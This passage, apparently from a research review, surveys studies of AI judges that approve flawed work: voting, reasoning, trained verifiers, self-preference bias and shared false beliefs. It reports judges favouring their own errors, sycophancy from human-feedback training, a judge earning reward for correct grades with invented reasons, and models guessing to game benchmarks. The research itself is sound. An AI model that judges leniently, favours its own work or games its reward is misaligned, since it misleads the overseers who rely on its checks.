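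*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with repeated sampling in three small Qwen3 models. The models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% and used 1.82 times the compute. Combining several outputs without reasoning used three times the compute and raised accuracy by about one point.

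Thinking helped most on difficult comparisons. It raised the same model's accuracy from 77% to 96% on the reasoning questions, but by only one point on easy chat questions. The smallest model stayed below 50% on difficult chat questions with or without thinking, so thinking did not make up for its lack of ability. On safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model was more accurate with a detailed rubric (95%) than with thinking (88%).

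Reasoning helped more than voting here, as it did in the results on agents' trajectories. But Jayarao and colleagues report only pairwise accuracy, which can't show whether reasoning made the judges less likely to accept flawed work.

### Training a judge to check answers

Training can produce much larger gains. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) trained a judge with reinforcement learning on competition maths problems with known answers. The judge received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The training set left out problems that the generator always or never solved, because the judge could learn to get those verdicts right by recognising how hard the problem was, without checking the solution.

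Training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. Majority voting with up to 64 verdicts raised it further, to 97.5%, a smaller gain than training's but one that removed more than half of the remaining errors. Wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections both became rarer as the number of votes increased, but Shi and Jin show this only in a graph and don't give a figure for TNR.

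The 2025 problems are a cleaner test because Shi and Jin used the 2024 set to choose the final version of the judge. Accuracy on the 2025 problems levelled off at 96.0%. They attribute the remaining failures to a bias in the model that more compute could not remove. Some errors were concentrated on particular problems, including one that the generator usually solved, where the judge failed on 17 of 64 solutions.

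These results suggest that training and voting work well together, because training can increase the number of items on which most of the judge's verdicts are right. The judge was somewhat less accurate on solutions from other generators, at about 90% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although it had trained only on problems with explicit answers, it also caught seven of eight flawed proofs and accepted both correct ones. Ten proofs are too few to estimate its TNR reliably.

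Training can also teach a model to choose among several lines of reasoning. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) had language models check real claims containing numbers against retrieved evidence. One claim was that Kenyans abroad had sent home over 400 billion shillings. One source confirmed this and another gave the equivalent amount in dollars, but the model treated the two figures as inconsistent and called the evidence conflicting.

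To reduce such mistakes, the researchers sampled several lines of reasoning and trained a smaller model to select the best one. This worked better than a majority vote, and the improvement came from the trained selector. A version that used the extra compute only on complex claims improved performance by 18.8% over a single attempt. Professional fact-checkers provided the reference verdicts, and the study reports F1 scores for each type of verdict instead of TNR.

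### Proofs and the power of a single objection

A mathematical proof is harder to check than a numerical answer because a program can't compare it with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts grade proofs as sound, slightly flawed or fundamentally flawed, then trained a judge to predict the grades. The judge could earn a full reward by giving the right grade for an invented reason, so the researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real. This raised the quality of the judge's explanations, as scored by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of its grades.

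For the hardest problems, the trained model was run with a very large amount of compute. It started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the objections from those checks, until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds of revision were complete. According to human experts, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

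Requiring a proof to pass every check can reject flawed proofs that a majority vote would approve. If the judge approves a proof with probability q on each independent check, the proof passes n checks with probability qⁿ. A flawed proof with q = 0.9 would almost always win a majority vote, but it has only about a 0.1% chance of passing 64 checks. The rule can also reject correct proofs. One with q = 0.99 passes all 64 checks only 53% of the time, so the judge must almost never object to a correct proof. If the judge never notices a flaw, so that q = 1, adding more checks won't catch it.

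Shao and colleagues observed that extra samples made the judge more likely to find a real problem. They don't report TNR or measure how much training and sampling each contributed to the final performance.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a similar rule without training the judges. On olympiad proofs graded by people, majority voting changed almost nothing, while rejecting a proof after any single objection brought steady gains. They then improved the method by checking the whole proof first, followed by its halves and quarters. On 1,000 proofs, this raised GPT-5-mini's TNR from about 66% to 82% and lowered its TPR from 92% to 85%. (The 66% follows from the published TPR and a combined score.)

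The signal detection formulas give a slight rise in d′, from about 1.8 to 1.9, and a shift in the criterion from −0.49 to −0.07. The procedure therefore reduced over-approval mainly by making the judge stricter. These figures include the effect of checking smaller parts, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition.

A stricter rule can reject too much good work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which also requires every run to accept a proof, notes that more runs can add objections but never remove them. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), error-finding prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The researchers then searched for a combination of specialised prompts that would reject fewer correct proofs while still catching errors.

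Some apparent mistakes by strict judges are mistakes in the reference labels. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected although the benchmark marked them correct. Ten contained serious errors that the human graders had missed, six had minor errors, and four of the objections were baseless. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Rejecting a proof over a single objection therefore works much better when the judge's objections are usually right.

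## Theories of why a model approves work like its own

Random mistakes would lead a judge to reject correct work as well as approve flawed work, so they alone can't explain why judges lean towards approval. Researchers have proposed several causes for this leaning. Some apply only to work that resembles what the judge would have produced, while others apply to any work, and several can affect the same judge at once. These causes imply different effects of extra compute, so the experiments on voting, reasoning and panels can partly test them.

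### Shared false beliefs

The simplest explanation is that a model checks answers with the same information it uses to produce them. A model's "belief" here means only the answer it gives to a question on nearly every attempt. If a model answers according to its beliefs, its wrong answers come from false beliefs, and a judge with the same beliefs will approve them.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each and holds a false belief on 20 of them. When it judges its own answers, every answer matches its belief, so it accepts all 20 errors. Suppose a second model, which also holds false beliefs on 20 of the questions, independently of the first, judges the same answers. It shares about a fifth of the first model's false beliefs, so it accepts about 4 of the 20 errors. It also rejects about 16 of the 80 correct answers.

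| | Model judging its own answers | Judge with independent beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Verdicts that are right | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The two judges are equally accurate, but only the second catches any errors.

Some errors are random slips on questions that the model usually gets right. Let b be the chance that the model answers a particular two-option question wrongly on a fresh attempt. A judge that solves the question again and compares answers will accept a wrong answer with probability b. Questions with a high b also produce more of the errors in the first place, so the model accepts its own errors at an average rate of

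mean(b) + variance(b) / mean(b).

An independent judge with the same error rate accepts them at rate mean(b), so the second term is the own-error excess. It depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across questions. In the example, b is 1 on 20 questions and 0 on the rest, which gives an excess of 0.16/0.20, or 80 percentage points. If b were 0.2 on every question, the excess would be zero.

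Sampling more verdicts can catch errors that come from slips, but not those that come from false beliefs. If 15 of 20 errors come from false beliefs and 5 from slips, repeated voting will catch at most 5. Longer reasoning helps only if it changes the belief, for example by correcting a calculation that the model gets wrong when it answers quickly.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often six open models repeat their errors on questions about medical images. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Compatible answers may not contain exactly the same mistake, but the result suggests that most of these errors were closer to stable errors than to random slips. The study also found an own-error excess in all six models.

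Different models can share false beliefs too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys.

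Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that Andrade and colleagues found more over-approval of agents' trajectories when the agent was strong relative to the judge. A judge that compared the work with its own false beliefs should often have rejected a stronger agent's good runs. Judges of trajectories don't usually solve the task themselves, so shared beliefs probably explain more about judging questions with a definite answer than about judging agents' behaviour.

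### The link between generating and classifying

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved an inequality that relates how often a model writes errors to how well it can tell errors from valid text. The inequality applies to base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They divided plausible texts into valid texts and errors, and assumed that the training data contain only valid texts.

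To turn the model into a classifier, the researchers call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test this classifier on a mixture in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. The inequality is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of the test mixture that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution.

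The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. A wrongly approved error has a probability above 1/|E| in the model but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For wrongly rejected valid texts, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model puts the same total probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. Valid texts below the cut-off can hold at most |V|/|E| of it, so the rest must fall on errors.

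In the version of the theorem with prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. For a question about someone's birthday, there are two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so this term is about 0.005. If the classifier gets 10% of the mixture wrong and δ is zero, the model must produce errors at least 19.5% of the time.

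The inequality does not prove that models are lenient judges. It says that poor classification forces a model to write errors, whereas a model that writes many errors may still classify the test mixture well. It also counts wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections together. Two imaginary models, both with δ = 0, show how little it settles (leaving out "I don't know" as an answer):

- The first model knows nothing about birthdays and gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It writes errors nearly all the time but never approves one.
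- The second model splits its probability equally between the right date and one particular wrong date for each person. Both dates are above the cut-off. The classifier gets only about 0.14% of the test mixture wrong, because a randomly drawn wrong date is rarely the tempting one. Yet it approves every wrong date that the model would actually write.

The second model also shows why a judge can do well on randomly planted errors and badly on its own.

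The theorem does not cover a judge that reasons or votes. Its classifier applies a fixed cut-off to fixed probabilities, so running it again gives the same verdict. Later training can also change the calibration the result depends on. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a graph showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The theory does offer an explanation for some false beliefs. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from a general pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Sampling more verdicts from the same model cannot supply the missing facts.

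### Familiar text

A judge may also favour text that it finds familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the text high probability. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model. If judges treat familiarity as a sign of quality, they will favour their own work even without recognising it as theirs, and will favour another model's work just as much when it is equally familiar.

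Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on conversations in which people had chosen the better of two answers. Of six open models, four favoured lower-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the preference at a given difference in perplexity was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

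GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they could not test whether familiarity was the reason for this preference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, examined a different explanation, that the judge recognises its own text. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

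The researchers then labelled each summary with its source and swapped the labels. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary that carried their own name. The swap had no clear effect on them on the other dataset, or on Llama 2 on either. Panickssery and colleagues note that a correlation between recognition and preference does not prove that one causes the other. Models they trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same trend line between recognition and preference.

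Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both ideas on work with flaws that can be checked objectively. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If familiarity fully explained the bias, this ratio should be close to 1 among similarly familiar texts.

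For the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 0.94 on a set of instruction-following tasks and 1.03 on medical conversations, but 1.48 on programming tasks. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect on code. Among the judge's own outputs on code, the ratio was 1.88 for those it identified as its own and 0.72 for the rest. On instruction-following, recognition made little difference (1.16 against 1.09).

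Style may be one cause of familiarity. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 study of self-preference, reports that the style of a response and the data used in a judge's later training both affect the bias. It treats both as part of a judge's preference for its own text, and changing either can reduce that preference.

If familiarity causes over-approval, repeated verdicts from one model should help little, because the model gives the same text the same probability every time. A panel should help if different texts are familiar to different members. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge's verdict less weight when the text is unusually familiar to that judge. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on instruction-following, though longer reasoning could in principle outweigh the effect of familiarity.

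Familiar prose can't explain the over-approval in the agent study, because those judges saw none of the agents' prose.

### Training on human approval

Another possible source of over-approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that turns a base model into an assistant. People compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them to a true one, the training rewards agreement. Andrade and colleagues suggest this explanation, citing work by Sharma and colleagues on models that confuse truthfulness with satisfying human raters.

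Such training could turn mistakes that raters make only some of the time into a consistent bias. Suppose raters compare a verdict that approves a flawed piece of work with one that rejects it, and they notice a certain kind of flaw 40% of the time. They prefer the rejection when they notice the flaw and the approval when they don't, so approval wins 60% of the comparisons. A model that fully maximises this reward will approve work with that kind of flaw every time, because approval has the higher expected reward.

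Majority voting could not correct such a judge, since nearly every sample would approve the work. Longer reasoning might even produce a more persuasive defence of it. A panel of models from different companies would also help less than expected if the companies trained them on similar human preferences. Unlike familiarity, this explanation accounts for leniency towards unrelated models and work that contains no prose.

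The evidence is indirect, however. A direct test would compare a model's verdicts on the same work, with the same prompt, before and after training on human preferences. Agreeing with a user is also different from approving a third party's work, since a user who asks for a strict check may prefer a justified rejection.

Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests create a related incentive. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model earns more points by guessing than by admitting uncertainty, whatever its chance of being right. That may help explain why judges rarely choose "uncertain" when a template includes that option. It doesn't explain why their guesses favour approval, because a wrong rejection loses just as many points as a wrong approval.

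### Knowledge that the judge does not use

A judge may be able to identify what good work requires but fail to apply those requirements once it sees a candidate. For example, before it sees a run, a model may be able to identify that an agent has to compare prices to find the cheapest product. When it evaluates the finished run, the same model may discuss only what the agent did and not mention that the agent never compared prices.

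Andrade and colleagues proposed this explanation because their models could describe desired behaviour much as people would, yet still approved runs that fell short of it. An ordinary judge samples its reasoning and verdict from a distribution that depends on the task, the instructions and the whole trajectory. When a model describes good behaviour before judging, it samples that description from a distribution that depends on much less, such as the task and an opening screenshot. Seeing the trajectory can make the model less likely to produce some of the relevant knowledge. As a possible cause, they cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li on how the way information is presented in training can make it hard for a model to retrieve later.

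The effect of extra verdicts then depends on how the system combines them. Suppose the judge has a 30% chance of recalling the missing requirement each time it evaluates the work, and rejects the work whenever it does. With nine independent verdicts, a majority will reject the work only 10% of the time, but at least one will reject it 96% of the time. A majority vote would therefore discard most of the knowledge that the extra verdicts recovered. Longer reasoning should help somewhat because the judge has more chances to recall the requirement. Asking the judge for the requirements before showing it the work should help more, and Andrade and colleagues' method of doing this reduced over-approval.

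If this explanation is right, a model that can't see the candidate should give the right standard or answer, whereas if the model holds a false belief, it should repeat the mistake. The 79.0% repetition rate that Jin and colleagues found for medical images favours false beliefs, since unused knowledge could explain at most about a fifth of those errors. The proportions may differ for web tasks, because knowing that a shopper must compare prices is much easier than identifying a subtle feature in a scan.

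Some judges recall the relevant requirement and approve the work anyway, as in the red blanket case, so a failure to retrieve knowledge cannot explain those approvals. The proposed origin in training is also still a hypothesis, because Andrade and colleagues tested changes to the judging procedure and did not retrain the models.

### Base rates

Leniency can also be the most accurate policy for a weak judge. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, a judge that approved every comment would have been correct about 92.5% of the time. A judge that learned to maximise accuracy on such feedback would reject a comment only on strong evidence.

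The signal detection model gives the best threshold exactly. Let g be the share of work that is correct, and measure the evidence x from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so that correct work averages d′/2 and flawed work averages −d′/2. With curves of equal spread, evidence x is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from correct work as from flawed work. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the work is correct are

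[g / (1 − g)] × e^(d′x).

A judge that maximises accuracy should approve whenever these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

c* = −(1/d′) × ln[g / (1 − g)].

If half the work is correct, c* is zero, the neutral threshold. If most of the work is correct, c* is negative, so the best judge is lenient. The weaker the judge (the smaller its d′), the further the best threshold moves from neutral. The table uses a d′ of 1.2, roughly that of the Gemini judge on VisualWebArena.

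| Share of work that is correct | Best threshold c* | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the likelier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.05 | 32% | 95% | 81% | 78% |
| 47% | 0.10 | 69% | 76% | 73% | 53% |
| 75% | −0.92 | 94% | 38% | 80% | 75% |
| 92.5% | −2.09 | 99.6% | 7% | 92.7% | 92.5% |

In the last row, the most accurate policy catches 7% of flawed work and is only 0.2 points more accurate than approving everything. A developer who selects judges by accuracy on such data will therefore tend to select very lenient ones.

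The judges of programming feedback were stricter than this policy. One judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% has a criterion of about −1.2, while the criterion that maximises accuracy for its d′ is about −2.3. Its accuracy on the full set would be 90.7%, lower than if it approved everything. A prior that most work is good may partly explain these judges' leniency, but their criteria did not maximise accuracy on this set.

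Under this explanation, extra compute helps only if the judge's threshold changes as its evidence improves. For the judge in the last row, the most favourable case is that all the spread in its evidence comes from independent noise between runs. Averaging nine runs would then raise d′ from 1.2 to 3.6. If the judge keeps its old threshold of −2.09, it will approve practically all flawed work, because the average evidence for a flawed piece is well above that, at −0.6. If it adopts the best threshold for the new d′, it can reject 86% of flawed work and still approve 99% of correct work.

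A higher penalty for wrongful approval also changes the best threshold. If a wrongful approval costs λ times as much as a wrongful rejection, the formula becomes

c* = (1/d′) × {ln λ − ln[g / (1 − g)]}.

When 92.5% of work is correct, a neutral threshold is best if the penalty λ is about 12.3. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar penalty for models that answer questions. They would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and would deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, which would move the best threshold in the last row from −2.09 to −0.26.

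The agent benchmarks are evidence against the idea that judges adapt to the base rate of the work they receive. Agents succeeded in 47% of VisualWebArena runs and 22% of OSWorld runs, so the most accurate judge would have been slightly strict on the first and considerably stricter on the second. The Gemini judge was lenient on both, with thresholds that would have been best if about 69% of the VisualWebArena runs and 85% of the OSWorld runs had succeeded. It might have learned in training to expect mostly good work, but a single fixed expectation would not produce two such different figures.

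## Experiments on whether models favour their own errors

If over-approval comes from shared false beliefs or familiar text, a judge should accept its own errors more readily than other models' errors. If it comes from training on human approval, from the judge failing to use what it knows, or from base rates, the judge should be lenient towards anyone's work. Researchers can test this by giving the same judge wrong answers from several models, including its own. They have to account for some models' errors being more convincing to every judge.

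### The cross-generator audit

Jin and colleagues separated these effects in a study of medical image questions. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets, for example about a visible abnormality or its location. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, with access to the image and the question but not the reference answer.

The judges accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average. The published averages imply that they also accepted about 84% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about −0.8. The judges were therefore lenient and barely able to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers replaced the image with the most similar one they could find, the judges still approved 74% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 80% of the right ones, although some replacements may have shown the same abnormality.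 Medical images are a hard case, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on samples of everyday images for the five models compared.

To test whether models favour their own errors, Jin and colleagues kept only the 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, which gave 122,364 verdicts. The prompt was always the same and did not reveal which model had written the answer.

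Their statistical model works with odds, meaning the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. In simplified form it is

odds of acceptance = judge's leniency × persuasiveness of the generator's errors × own-error factor,

where the own-error factor applies only if the judge and the generator are the same model. A judge that accepts most errors, whatever their origin, gets a high leniency factor. A generator whose errors fool every judge gets a high persuasiveness factor. An own-error factor above 1 means that the judge accepts its own errors more often than those two factors predict. The full model also adjusts for the dataset, the question, the particular answer and the way each judge responds to each question.

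An imaginary example with two models shows why the adjustment matters. As judges, model A has a leniency of 2 and model B has 1. A's errors have a persuasiveness of 1 and B's have 3. Both models have an own-error factor of 3.

| | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | odds 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 (86% accepted) | odds 2 × 3 = 6 (86% accepted) |
| Judge B | odds 1 × 1 = 1 (50% accepted) | odds 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 (90% accepted) |

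Judge A favours its own errors even though it accepts both models' errors equally often, because B's errors are more persuasive and an impartial judge would have accepted them more often. With two models, a researcher can estimate only a single factor, shared by both judges, for how much a judge favours its own errors. Six models are enough to estimate a separate factor for each judge.

All six judges had an own-error excess in the real data. The first column of figures below gives the own-error factor (an adjusted odds ratio). The other two columns give results from a follow-up test, in percentage points.

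| Judge | Own-error odds ratio | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

If a judge would accept another model's error half the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept its own error 70% of the time, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means 90%. The average gap between the two rates is smaller than in these examples, because judges accept some answers nearly always and others nearly never, whichever model wrote them.

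The follow-up test examined whether the judges favoured their own errors in particular or all of their own answers. It used 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The 7.1-point difference between these two gaps is statistically significant, but it would fall to about 3 points if Gemma-4-E4B were excluded.

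Jin and colleagues treat a judge's extra acceptance of right answers from its own model as a general preference for that model's output. Shared beliefs would also produce this excess, because a judge rejects another model's right answer when it contradicts the judge's own false belief. The audit therefore shows that the excess exists, but not whether shared beliefs or familiar wording cause it.

### Answering again without seeing the first answer

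A more direct test of a model's beliefs is to ask it the same question again with its first answer hidden. Jin and colleagues did this for 1,503 wrong answers, and 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a second count, which checked first whether each new answer was right, 125 (8.3%) were right, 75.7% repeated the error or were compatible with it, and 16.0% were wrong in a different way or unclear.

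So few corrections support the theory of shared false beliefs over that of unused knowledge. (A low sampling temperature would also make a model repeat itself, so some of the repeated errors may be less stable than they look.)

The researchers also judged answers by having the model answer the question again and accepting the original answer if the two agreed. The published averages imply that this method accepted about 90% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. It was also much more lenient than ordinary judging. When a model looks at a proposed answer, it sometimes notices an error that it would have repeated when answering again.

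Results from text-only judges also suggest that knowledge matters. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges answered each question themselves and used that answer as a reference. They became much better at catching wrong answers when their own answer was right, but risked rejecting correct work when their own answer was wrong.

### Errors that different models share

Another model can hold the same false belief, and then its verdict is no more useful than the generator's own. This is what distorted the grades when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for others. Let s be the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The judge then overstates the other model's accuracy by

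s × P(both wrong) − P(model right, judge wrong).

The first term is the credit for shared mistakes, and the second is the credit the judge wrongly withholds. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models, assuming that the judge is 80% accurate and that s is 0.6, the average on one of the leaderboards Kim and colleagues studied.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
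| Both wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Model right, judge wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 65.6% | 82.8% |
| Share of the model's wrong answers accepted | 24% | 48% |

The judge overrates the weaker model and underrates the stronger one, the pattern Kim and colleagues found. But it accepts the stronger model's errors twice as often as the weaker model's, because most of the stronger model's errors are on questions the judge also gets wrong. A judge can therefore underrate a strong model overall and still miss about half its mistakes.

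Two models from the same company are only modestly more likely to give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points on the leaderboard with 71 models and by 6.6 points on the one with 349. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard.

Models also make the same mistakes when they judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, compared ordinary AI judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. The researchers expected the two designs to fail on different items. They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded work, and checked the verdicts of three AI judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on the same items.

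The AI judges repeated 96.0% of the confident errors of Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, and 86.5% of those of Perplexity's Decider. To find out how much of this repetition came from the judges' general leanings, the researchers measured how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other work with the same criterion and human label. Those rates predicted that the judges would repeat only 50.3% and 47.9% of the errors. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% and 79.8% of them.

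Many of these shared errors were ratings that were too strict. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three AI judges gave lower ratings than people did on average. In one set of essays, human raters put 36% of the ratings in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the AI judges put more than about 4% there. Human raters had also disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of those errors are debatable. The study is strong evidence that unrelated judges fail on the same items, but it doesn't show that they fail by approving too much.

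### Stronger agents and more convincing failures

Andrade and colleagues compared several pairings of judge and agent on trajectories from VisualWebArena. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of its own agent's failures and 63% of the failures of agents built on two other models. This large gap may not mean that the judge favours its own errors, because its agent was also the most successful.

| Judge | Model behind the agent | Agent's success rate | TPR | TNR |
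|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 90% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33% | 84% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 93% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 31% | 85% | 42% |

The Gemini 2.0 judge's results help to separate the two explanations because neither agent it judged was its own. Its TNR was 14 points lower on the stronger agent than on the GPT-4o agent, and the Gemini 2.5 judge's TNR was 16 points lower. Only the 2-point difference between the judges could reflect the Gemini 2.5 judge favouring its own errors, and sampling error could easily explain it.

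Two Gemini models might also favour each other's work, which would hide an excess in this comparison, but the table shows no sign of that. The Gemini 2.5 judge caught the same share of failures from the Gemini 2.0 agent as from the GPT-4o agent, and the two agents succeeded about equally often.

The signal detection formulas suggest that the stronger agent's work looked more convincing to the judges whether or not it had succeeded, but that its failures were no harder to tell from its successes. The Gemini 2.5 judge had a d′ of about 1.2 on both its own agent and the GPT-4o agent, but its criterion was about −0.7 on the first and −0.3 on the second. The Gemini 2.0 judge shows the same pattern, with d′ values of 0.9 and 0.8 and criteria of −1.0 and −0.6.

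Judges also over-approved work by agents from other companies. Across both benchmarks, GPT-4.1 Mini caught 40% of failures and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caught 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged its own agent on one of them, caught 55%.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of the effect of the generator's strength. It used 15 models as both generators and judges, in every combination, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Strong models tend to fail on harder problems than weak ones, so comparing their errors directly would be unfair. The study therefore used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, and took one wrong solution per problem from each generator.

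Errors from stronger generators were still harder to catch for nearly all judges in all three subjects. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is from the judge's own model family, so favouritism may explain part of this gap, but the general pattern does not depend on it. The judges accepted correct solutions from strong generators only slightly more often than those from weak ones.

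Zhou and colleagues suggest, based on case studies, that weak models often contradict themselves, which gives the judge something to object to. A strong model that makes an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution reads like a sound one. Faulty answer keys may add to the effect, since an answer marked wrong is more likely to be correct if it came from a strong model.

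In Iyengar's experiments, unit tests passed far more of GPT-4o's wrong programs than Vicuna-7B's. Because unit tests have no beliefs or stylistic preferences, this result supports the view that a model's strength affects how often its errors are approved, apart from any similarity between the model and the judge.

A stronger judge does not always catch more errors. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the solutions to the reasoning problems, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the errors than GPT-4o did, though both caught fewer than half.

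### Judges that choose between answers

Studies in which a judge compares answers can isolate favouritism, though they cannot measure leniency directly. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how much of its vote the judge gave itself. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and had the judge vote again. Any drop in support is favouritism, because neither answer is now the judge's own.

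Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the judges' apparent self-preference exceeded the support they gave to other models' inferior answers. This excess varied widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote, 19 percentage points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers, while the excess for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.3 points. On news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had reported self-preference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave 18 to 23 points less support to their own inferior summaries than to other models'.

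Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Shared beliefs about the answer can't explain a preference between two responses that reach the same conclusion, so wording or style may account for part of the remaining favouritism. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the favouritism and often increased it in the Qwen models.

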